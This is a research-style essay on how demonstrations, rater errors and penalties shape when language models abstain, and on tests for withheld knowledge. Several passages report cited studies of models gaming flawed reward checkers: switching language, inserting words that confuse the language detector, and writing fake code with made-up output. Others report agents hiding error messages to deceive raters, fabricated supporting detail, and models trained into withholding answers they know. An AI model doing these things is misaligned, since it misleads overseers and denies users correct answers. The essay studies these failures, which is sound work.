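The best evidence from realistic demonstrations comes from Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*. They started with answers that volunteers had written for Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and had an AI system split each answer into separate claims. To find out whether Qwen 3 4B knew a claim, they asked it five questions about the claim, twice each. They then made three versions of the training data, in which all, half or none of the factual claims they kept were known to the model. Each version contained the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and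 302 refusals. Afterwards, they asked for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia (the last column is calculated from their percentages):

| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | About 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | About 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | About 5,700 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but the one trained only on known claims declined to write 43% of the biographies, while the others declined 3% or fewer. This is good evidence that demonstrations beyond a model's knowledge make it answer when it should abstain. But the effect doesn't grow steadily with the share of unknown claims, because training on half unknown claims was about as bad as training only on unknown ones. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and the answers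 in the three versions differed somewhat in length.

Training only on known claims also reduced the number of supported claims the user received by more than a third. Becker and colleagues found that nearly all the biographies a closely related version of the model refused to write were of people about whom an ordinarily trained model had made things up. On a broader test, though, it sometimes refused to describe well-known subjects.

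### Do uninformed writers teach models to hold back?

Researchers have tested this half of the argument much less directly. In the closest experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model with random "I don't know" labels, which imitate a writer whose ignorance is unrelated to the model's. The model then abstained as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, as in the example of the 100 questions, so it withheld answers it could probably have given. But Kang and colleagues used the random labels as a comparison for the targeted ones, and a real writer's gaps in knowledge are not random. A writer who knows nothing about railways might teach the model to abstain only on questions about railways.

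Teaching a model to say "I don't know" can reduce its correct answers, even when the labels match what it doesn't know. In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced those answers with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% for a model trained on the original answers. Wrong answers fell far more, from 57% to 22% of all questions, so many developers would accept the loss. But these labels came from testing the model itself, and a writer who chose them based only on what they themselves didn't know would presumably do worse.

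Writers who stick to well-known facts can also harm a model, even if they never write "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues trained a model either on facts it always got right or on facts it got right only some of the time. On new questions that it had also got right only some of the time, accuracy was 60% after the first kind of training and 70% after the second. Demonstrations slightly beyond what the model reliably knows seem to help it use knowledge it would otherwise fail to produce.

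Newer work provides mostly indirect evidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models given an "Unknown" option chose it for 34.5% of answerable questions. It attributes the largest part of this excess to instruction tuning, which includes demonstrations, and suggests that models learn a broad rule that "Unknown" is often acceptable when a question takes some reasoning. But it did not vary what the writers knew. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that training models to abstain can make them too cautious, and tries to prevent this by basing the training data on the model's own beliefs. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a weaker supervisor's labels only where the stronger model doesn't know the answer. These last two papers try to avoid the problem and don't measure how much harm an uninformed writer does.

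A direct test would give people questions that a model reliably answers but they mostly can't. Researchers would train one copy of the model on what these people wrote and another on answers from people who knew, then compare how often each copy abstained on new questions that the original model could answer. The people should be free to write whatever they normally would, because someone who doesn't know who designed a Victorian station may not write "I don't know". They might look up the architect or write a vague paragraph about Victorian stations. A model that copied the vague paragraph would leave out the architect's name without declining to answer.

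## How wrong labels change when a model chooses to answer

When raters mark a model's own answers, the model learns by trial and error which answers are rewarded, and "I don't know" is one answer it can try. How often it learns to abstain depends on the reward for each outcome and how often the raters' marks are wrong.

A simple scoring rule gives the model 1 point for an answer marked right, 0 for abstaining, and −L for an answer marked wrong, where the developer chooses the penalty L.

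### The case for penalizing errors

Kalai and colleagues support such penalties because most tests of language models have none. If L is 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers compare versions of a model partly by their scores on such tests, so the tests also influence what the models learn.

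Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (the last column is calculated from their figures):

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Points per 100 questions if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

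In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalizing wrong answers would make it worthwhile to reduce hallucinations. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors, but it also removed some right answers, so all four models became less accurate. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%. When the researchers stated the scoring rule, including the penalty, in each question and scored the answers by it, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

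If a model is right with probability p and the marks are always correct, the expected reward for answering is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero when

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

The answering threshold t is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

A reward model trained on rankings has no explicit penalty, but its scores imply a threshold. If it scores an accepted answer a, an abstention b and a flagged answer c, the threshold is t = (b − c) / (a − c). Raters in effect set a penalty when they rank "I don't know" above answers they believe to be false.

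### The threshold when raters make mistakes

Suppose raters flag a share f of true answers and pass a share m of false ones. An answer that is true with probability p then passes with probability

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m

The first term counts true answers that raters accept, and the second counts false answers that they miss. The reward depends on the mark, so answering pays when q is above t. Rearranging gives

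p > (t − m) / (1 − f − m)

as long as f + m is below 1. With perfect raters, f and m are both 0 and the threshold is t again. If raters miss 10% of false answers, the thresholds are:

| Share of true answers flagged (f) | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 2.17 | 2.67 |

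With a penalty of 1 and f = 0.1, the two kinds of error cancel out and the threshold is the intended 50%. At f = 0.4, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. At f = 0.6, the threshold is 133%, which no probability can reach, so even a model that is certain of the right answer should not give it.

If a model is certain and correct, its answer passes with probability 1 − f, so answering loses points on average once the false-alarm rate f is above 1 − t, or 1/(1 + L). That limit is 50% for a penalty of 1, 25% for a penalty of 3, and 10% for a penalty of 9. A developer might choose a high penalty for medical questions because mistakes there are dangerous, but a higher penalty also means that fewer false alarms are enough to make correct answers lose points. The false-alarm rates in *But it sounded confident* are 3.5% for chest pain, which is below the 25% limit, and almost 30%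 for a child's high fever, which is above it. With raters like these and a penalty of 3, a model that knew both answers would score best by answering the chest pain question and withholding its answer about the fever.

Missed errors have the opposite effect and lower the confidence at which the model should answer. If raters flag 10% of true answers but pass 40% of false ones, the threshold for a penalty of 1 falls to 0.2, so the model should guess even when it is probably wrong. If the share of false answers that raters pass (m) is above the threshold under accurate labels (t), the model should answer everything.

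A rater's overall accuracy doesn't show whether their marks will make the model answer too rarely or too often. Suppose one group of raters has f = 0.4 and m = 0.1, and another has f = 0.1 and m = 0.4. If half of the answers are true, both groups are right 75% of the time, about the same as the single raters in the study by Jain and colleagues. But the first group's marks set the threshold at 0.8, and the second group's set it at 0.2.

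### When a false answer is more likely to pass

If f + m is above 1, then 1 − f is below m, which means that a true answer is less likely to pass than a false one. Rearranging the inequality now means dividing by a negative number, which reverses it:

p < (m − t) / (f + m − 1)

Suppose f = 0.7, m = 0.6 and L = 1. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is below one third, because a true answer passes 30% of the time and loses 0.4 points on average, while a false one passes 60% of the time and gains 0.2. If f + m = 1, the marks don't depend on whether the answer is true, so the model should answer every question if m is above t and none if m is below it.

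Few raters are this bad over a whole dataset, but raters can be this bad on a single question. Most raters who see the railway station question will flag the local architect and pass the famous one. The average m can hide this too, because the same raters would probably flag most other wrong names. A model only needs to find the one false answer that passes, which it can do if it learns to predict what raters believe.

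### Why the average hides the damage

False alarms probably vary by subject. Suppose 90% of questions are on familiar topics, where raters flag 5% of true answers, and 10% are on obscure ones, where they flag 65%. If the model is right equally often on both, the average false alarm rate is 11%, which looks harmless. With m = 0.1 and a penalty of 1, that average gives a threshold of 0.51, but the actual thresholds are 0.47 for familiar topics and 1.6 for obscure ones. A model that can tell the two apart would therefore earn the most reward by answering familiar questions almost normally and never answering obscure ones, even though obscure questions are where it could add the most to what people know.

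Automatic graders can be just as uneven. *Checking the Checkers* describes a grader without an answer key that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. If it also passed 10% of wrong answers, then with a penalty of 1, the model's confidence threshold for answering would be 0.45 on the easy problems and 0.98 on the hard ones.

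*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar concentration of missed errors in training on programming tasks. Weak tests had at most a small effect on the model's overall performance on new problems. But nearly half of the reward the tests gave in error went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified by examining the code beforehand. The paper concludes that averages are too coarse to check the quality of rewards.

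### Random mistakes mostly slow learning

The threshold applies to an ideal model that knows the error rates and maximizes its reward. Real training changes a model in small steps, and much of the research on it is more encouraging. That research concerns rewards from automatic checks, such as tests of whether a program works.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a common training method in which the model gives several answers to each question, and each step makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. They assumed that the checker's mistakes were random, so that every true answer had the same chance f of being rejected and every false answer the same chance m of passing. On average, a true answer then earns more than a false one by

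J = (1 − f) − m = 1 − f − m

This is the same expression as the denominator of the threshold. If w is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, it changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the speed of learning and σ measures the spread of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, however noisy the checker. Noise makes this slower but doesn't change the end point. If J is zero, nothing is learned, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs with artificial checking errors, learning did reverse at about J = 0.

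Other experiments support this only in part. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4. Under a fixed training budget, errors that slow learning can also lower the final score. In one experiment by Rad and colleagues, where J was 0.3 and most errors were false alarms, the model scored 16.0, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards.

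A more important limit is that these models could not gain anything by abstaining. The sign of J determines which answer is best, but whether the model should answer at all also depends on the penalty. With f = 0.6 and m = 0.1, J is 0.3, so a model that has to answer should still learn to prefer the truth. With the same raters and a penalty of 1, a model that can abstain should stop answering.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to avoid

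Raters' mistakes aren't random in this sense, so a model can learn which answers they flag.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors by building them into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With the correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

In one test, the checker rejected correct answers that used a common notation for formulas. The models dropped the notation and then learned the arithmetic, reaching about the same accuracy as with the correct checker, though it took them longer. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. One model then learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repeated English words that confused the language detection program.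 Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

Systematic missed errors did much more harm than false alarms. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation code, made up its output, and lost nearly all their ability to solve the problems. Missed errors let a model earn the reward without solving the problem, whereas false alarms still leave only correct answers rewarded, so training continues to push the model toward correct answers that pass.

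False alarms may do more harm when they come from an ordinary checker than when researchers introduce them. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a rule-based math checker rejected correct answers. These mistakes slowed early learning and left the final score at 51.8, compared with 54.5 after the researchers repaired them.

### A fact with only one right answer

In the arithmetic experiments, the models avoided the false alarms by writing the same number in a different way. This doesn't work for the railway station, because a rater who credits the famous architect will reject the local man's name, the only true answer, in any language or notation.

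The reassuring result therefore probably doesn't carry over to such facts. This is an inference that Egashira and colleagues did not test. They do note that a model can't improve in a subject where the checker rejects every answer, because all its attempts earn the same reward.

The effect of wrongly flagging a correct name depends on how the model's other options score. If annotators flag every name and abstaining scores no higher, training on this question has no effect, and the model may go on naming the right man. If they accept the famous architect, training rewards that false answer. If abstaining scores 0 and a flagged answer loses a point, "I don't know" becomes the highest-scoring honest option. So adding a penalty to reduce hallucinations can encourage the model to withhold a correct answer, even where the wrong label would otherwise have been harmless.

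As with rankings, the model is more likely to learn a general pattern than to learn that this particular name gets marked wrong. If it learns to avoid questions about minor buildings, it may withhold answers that no rater has seen.

### The abstention trap

Even when the answer key is right, penalties can make a model abstain too much. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two open models on questions that people had typed into Google. With the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the models stopped abstaining altogether. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, they abstained on more than half of the questions. The table also includes the researchers' own method, KARL (the last column is calculated from their percentages):

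| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Points per 100 questions if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −17 |
| No penalty | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 13 |
| Penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −22 |
| No penalty | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26 |
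| Penalty of 1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 7 |
| KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2 |

Trained with the penalty, Qwen gave about half as many right answers as before training, and less than a third as many as after training without a penalty. Some of the extra right answers without a penalty must have been lucky guesses. Under the rule's own scoring, the penalty worked as intended, and for Qwen it did better than KARL. But a user who wants answers gets far fewer right ones along with the lower error rate.

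Gao and colleagues trace the excess abstention to what they call the "abstention trap". Training compares a group of responses to each question. Early on, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. Abstentions score 0 and wrong answers −1, so these groups push the model toward abstaining. In the worst case, with small training batches, the model soon abstained on everything. All the responses in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

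False alarms, where raters flag right answers as wrong, should make the model more likely to get stuck abstaining. If raters flag the right answers in a group of right answers and abstentions, the rewards are the same as for a group of wrong answers and abstentions, so training pushes the model toward abstaining just as strongly.

Wrong labels would also undermine KARL, which rewards abstaining only if none of the model's answers to a question was marked right. If at least one was, KARL penalizes abstentions as well as errors. With an accurate key, this separates the questions a model can answer from those it can't. But if raters always mark the local architect's name wrong and the model never gives the famous one, KARL would treat the station question as beyond the model's knowledge and give the model a full point for "I don't know".

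### How silence spreads to questions a model can answer

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that abstention can spread from the kinds of questions that lose a model points to questions it almost always gets right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model's first word had to either signal that it would answer or refuse, so the researchers could measure the exact probability of answering. On 500 easy questions not used in training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

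To find the cause, the researchers repeated the training, removing only the rewards from the hard questions. The median stayed at 1.000. So penalties on questions the model got wrong had taught it to withhold knowledge by refusing questions it got right, and this didn't require wrong labels.

Che and colleagues also explain why the model keeps declining to answer. If it answers with probability a, the effect of rewards on its training is proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand, so a model that rarely answers gets little training signal that answering would earn more reward. The penalty for drifting from the earlier model is supposed to prevent extreme changes, but its effect is multiplied by the same factor and shrinks too. The average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, so the training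 curve looks like progress.

In a single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, the probability of answering collapsed just as quickly but recovered after about 6,000 to 8,000 steps. At the end, the median was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model was still withholding many answers.

The collapse into refusal requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, the decision to answer must depend on internal signals that many questions share, and the model must be able to abstain during training. Che and colleagues built their question sets to meet the first condition, used only one family of models, and did not test refusals that the model phrases in its own words. They note that other projects have used a penalty of 1 without runaway refusal, possibly because their training questions were easier for the model. They propose having the model always answer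 and report its confidence during training, and applying the threshold only afterwards.

Wrong labels could create the first condition. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its training questions, and each answer earns 1 point if raters pass it and loses 1 if they flag it. If raters make no mistakes, answering everything earns an average of 0.4 points per question. If they flag 40% of true answers and pass 10% of false ones, only 45% of answers pass, and answering everything loses an average of 0.1 points per question. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody has shown it with human raters. Wrongly flagged answers on obscure topics could then stop the model from answering questions on familiar topics too, including those where raters make few mistakes.

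Changing the penalty may not help once the model has nearly stopped answering. Some training methods divide each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If a group contains one answer and many abstentions, this division leaves only the reward's sign, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues show that the threshold for answering is then 50%, whatever threshold the developer intended. With raters for whom f = 0.6 and m = 0.1, the model would still abstain.

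### Whether better answers can arrive in time

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar prediction on school mathematics. The model got 70.1% of the problems right before training, so answering every problem should score better on average than abstaining if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. In both runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up abstaining on nearly every problem. In the only run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, although that penalty was also above the limit.

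They attribute this to the model also getting better at the task during training. If its accuracy rises quickly enough, answering becomes worthwhile before the model stops doing it. But flagging true answers as false would lower the limit from the start. If raters flagged 20% of this model's true answers and passed 10% of its false ones, only 59% of its answers would pass and the limit would fall to about 1.4.

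Raters who can't recognize a true answer also give the model no reward for improving. Bottman and Oblomkov imitated this situation with logic puzzles. The model could either give a verdict, which always earned a fixed reward, or attempt to prove that verdict wrong. In one version, only valid proofs earned a reward. In the other, attempted proofs were rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start. They compared nine pairs of runs in which the fixed reward was initially higher than the average reward for attempting a proof. When only valid proofs were rewarded, the model kept attempting them in five runs, and two more runs had no clear outcome. When rewards were random, the model stopped attempting proofs in all nine.

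A rater with f + m = 1 is equally likely to pass true and false answers. On topics that raters know nothing about, a model therefore wouldn't get more reward by learning more.

### Winning the rater over

When a rater doubts a true answer, the model can withhold it or try to persuade the rater with supporting detail. For example, along with the local architect's name, it might mention his work for the railway company, two similar stations he built nearby, and where the drawings are kept.

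Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed what training does when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, a rater forms a belief about the rest and judges the result by its expected value under that belief. Training therefore maximizes the quality that raters perceive. For any way of behaving, let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate it and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

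perceived quality − true quality = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training finds the behavior with the highest perceived quality, but another behavior has higher true quality. Compared with the truly best behavior, the one training finds has at least as much perceived quality and less true quality, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Raters must therefore overestimate the model more (higher E⁺), underestimate it less (lower E⁻), or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the model gives up some true quality to correct the raters' low opinion of it.

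In one example, an AI agent installs software while a person sees only the log. If the agent hides the error messages, a failed installation looks successful, which is deceptive inflation. If it prints a long log that the person doesn't want, just to prove that the installation worked, it is overjustifying.

The theory is about events that raters can't see, but it applies similarly to unfamiliar claims whose truth they can't judge, and raters who flag a true claim as false are underestimating the answer. Suppose raters flag the correct name of the local architect 70% of the time when it appears alone, but only 20% of the time when it comes with supporting detail. If an unflagged answer earns 1, a flagged answer loses 1, and declining to answer earns 0, then a model that knows the name earns −0.4 on average for giving it alone and 0.6 for giving it with detail. Supporting detail therefore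 leads the model to give an answer it would otherwise withhold. However, a user who only wanted the name gets a longer answer, and the model may learn to add the same padding to answers that nobody would have doubted.

This is a fairly mild cost if the details are true and the rater can check them. The trouble is that details can also make false answers more convincing. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers missed more errors when an answer sounded assertive, and an invented archive reference might work in the same way. Suppose the added detail reduces false alarms to 20% but raises missed errors from 10% to 40%. With a penalty of 1, the answering threshold is then

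(0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.4) = 0.25

so the model should name an architect even when it is only a little more than 25% sure, and supply the supporting detail whether or not it is true.

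## How to tell withheld knowledge from missing knowledge

A model that has learned to avoid flags on obscure subjects may answer the railway station question with "I don't know". A model that never read about the station would give the same reply, and so might one that read about it but can't retrieve the name.

The fact is missing if nothing in the model's weights links the architect to the station. If the weights contain the link but the question doesn't bring it out, the model has a recall failure. If the model could produce the name but training has made "I don't know" the more likely reply, the problem is learned silence, the only one of the three that a reward for abstaining can cause. Recall failure and learned silence both count as withheld knowledge, which is knowledge that a model has by some test but doesn't state when asked.

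### Five tests of one obscure fact

Researchers have five main ways to look for a fact that a model doesn't state. For the station, one would expect roughly these results:

| Test | Fact missing | Recall failure | Learned silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | No name, or a guess | The name may appear if the wording is close to what the model read | The name may appear if the wording doesn't set off the habit |
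| Sample many answers | Scattered guesses | Mostly wrong names, with the right one now and then | Mostly "I don't know", but usually the right name when it answers |
| Offer his name among others | Chance | Better than chance | Better than chance |
| Read internal activations | No preference for his name | His name ranks high | His name ranks high |
| Retrain briefly on other questions | No change | The name sometimes appears | The name appears quickly |

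Most of the tests are better at showing that a fact is present than at showing why the model doesn't state it.

### Asking again

Rephrasing the question is the easiest test and probably the weakest. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and a more natural wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. If the model still answers "I don't know" to a reworded station question, we have learned very little about whether it knows the answer.

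Giving the model context helps more. Calderon and colleagues gave each model the original passage up to the missing name and counted the fact as encoded if the model got the name right more than half the time. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of those encoded facts. The problem was worse for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

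So if a leading model can't name the station's architect, recall failure is a serious possibility. But a fact from a parish newsletter is much more obscure than one from Wikipedia, and a researcher may not have the passage the model was trained on. The study's scores also exclude unattempted answers, so they mainly describe wrong answers rather than failures to answer.

For the sampling test, suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, of which 940 are "I don't know". If 50 of the other 60 name the local architect, guessing probably doesn't explain the agreement. If the 60 answers name 40 different people, the fact is probably missing. Never seeing the right name is weaker evidence that the fact is missing, because a name with a 0.3% chance of appearing in each answer has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 answers.

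More samples may also keep failing for the same reason. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning consistently increased the share of questions with at least one right answer, in some cases nearly doubling it, although most of the questions needed no deduction. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with meaningless text, "Let me think." repeated many times, still raised its accuracy on one test to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning.

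It therefore makes sense to sample answers with reasoning switched on. If the name then appears, the model may have recalled it or worked it out from other stations on the line. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of facts that models had encoded but couldn't directly recall, and only 5% to 20% of facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests recall is the more common explanation.

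### Offering the answer

A model may recognize a name it can't produce. Calderon and colleagues found that most models had more trouble with reversed questions. For example, the source text might start from a band and say that it first played at a certain club, while the reversed question asks which band first played there. When the models could choose from four options, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones.

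For the station, a researcher would list the local architect with three plausible alternatives. A random guess would be right 25% of the time, so the test needs several rounds with different alternatives. Even then, the model may choose the architect because his name often appears near the town's name, without having any information about who designed the station.

A smaller hint is to supply only the start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) began a model's reply with the first token of the right answer. A token is a short piece of text, such as a syllable or word, and every answer they used had at least two. The hint corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in 13 of 16 open models.

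The hint gives away part of the answer, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model had already learned the fact. As a check, Sok and colleagues compared correct beginnings of answers with incorrect ones to which the models assigned about the same probability. The models continued the correct ones with higher confidence, which suggests that they had some knowledge of the correct answers.

A hint also prevents the model from abstaining, because the reply has already begun with a name. To separate recall failure from learned silence, a researcher could begin the reply with "The architect was", which rules out "I don't know" without revealing any of the answer. In a check by Sok and colleagues, a generic opening didn't improve accuracy, as expected with recall failures. If such an opening reliably produced the local architect's name, learned silence would be the better explanation.

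### Knowledge inside the model and in its answers

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to measure unexpressed knowledge. It used about 1,700 questions asking who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. Such questions have one right answer and are hard to guess. Three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave 1,000 sampled answers per question, plus their single top answer. If a model never produced the right answer, the researchers added it from the answer key. Another model labeled each answer right or wrong.

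They then defined knowledge of a question as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

The value of K depends on how one scores the answers. To measure expressed knowledge, the researchers scored each answer by the probability that the model would produce it, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call it correct when asked. To measure internal knowledge, they used a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) to estimate whether the answer is right. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlapping facts.

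One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. With two right answers and four wrong ones, there were eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's scores gave these results:

| Score | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
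| Probability of calling it correct | Tie between BMW Group and Volvo Buses | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe beat the best expressed score for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher in relative terms. A gap of that size would mean, for example, that the probe ordered 70% of the pairs correctly when the best expressed score ordered 50% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

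In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples.

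A probe might learn a shortcut instead of detecting what the model knows. The most obvious shortcut, favoring answers the model is likely to give, doesn't fit the results here. The correct answers used in training were the model's own first choices, so a probe that had learned only this shortcut would have ranked an answer the model never produced near the bottom. But the study used one wording per question, and a single mislabeled answer can change whether a model counts as ranking a question's answers perfectly.

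The gap is also probably mostly recall failure. The prompt for Llama and Mistral allowed "None" as an answer but told the models to try their best, which discouraged them from withholding answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested only models that had already gone through instruction training, so their results can't show whether feedback caused any of the gap.

If a probe ranked the station's architect first, it would show that the activations contain information favoring his name, but the model might not use that information when it answers.

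### Hidden knowledge or a misplaced threshold

Some apparently hidden knowledge is visible in the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. An internal probe scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than an invalid one 96% of the time. Comparing the model's probabilities for "YES" and "NO" did so 89% of the time. These probabilities differed between valid and invalid conclusions, but the model favored "YES" so strongly that its answer never changed. Shifting the threshold for "YES" by one fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

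Villuri and colleagues conclude that a misplaced threshold explains most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge. That seems too broad, because they used small models and mainly logic problems. A misplaced threshold also can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Their more relevant objection is that when models wrote their own answers, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did.

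A learned tendency to say "I don't know" could still work much like the lean toward "YES". The model may strongly favor that response while giving the local architect a far higher probability than any other name. A researcher can check this from the output probabilities without a probe.

Activations might help explain why the model is silent. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues on a mechanism that makes a model decline by default. Signals that the model recognizes a name suppress this mechanism, and the model answers. If those signals were active for the station but the model still declined, it would be more likely that the model had learned to stay silent. But the signals might only mean that the model recognizes the station, not that it knows who the architect was.

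It would also help to know what a model's activations look like when it withholds knowledge it still has. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, provides a baseline. The researchers told an unchanged model to answer 120 questions with exactly "I don't know". Its knowledge was intact, so its activations can be compared with those of a model trained to suppress the same facts.

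### Retraining on other questions

Training a model on the station question would teach it the answer, so a retraining test has to train it on other facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to answer short factual questions without reasoning, rewarding right answers. They removed test questions that covered the same facts as the training questions. On questions people had typed into Google, Llama's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%.

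Before this training, the researchers had drawn 128 answers to each test question. When the model's initial answer was wrong but 9 to 16 of the samples were right, training corrected about 52% of the answers. When none of the samples was right, it still corrected 6% to 13%. With 256 samples, the original models could usually produce the same facts as the trained ones, so the training mostly made the models give right answers often that they had previously given rarely.

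If similar training made the model name the station's architect, his name was probably already in the weights, although the model might also have become better at guessing. The name could also be in the weights even if the model still didn't produce it. A learned habit of not answering should in principle be easier to reverse than a failure of recall, since the model only has to start answering, but a model that almost never answers produces few answers for training to reward.

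### Whether training widens the gap

The effect depends on what the training rewards. Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap with a reward for right answers. When they used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, Llama's accuracy rose only from 30.2% to 30.5%. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier findings that training on human preferences lowers scores on factual tests, but finds that reasoning models recall structured knowledge better than their base versions. A lower score alone doesn't show whether a model has forgotten a fact or stopped stating it.

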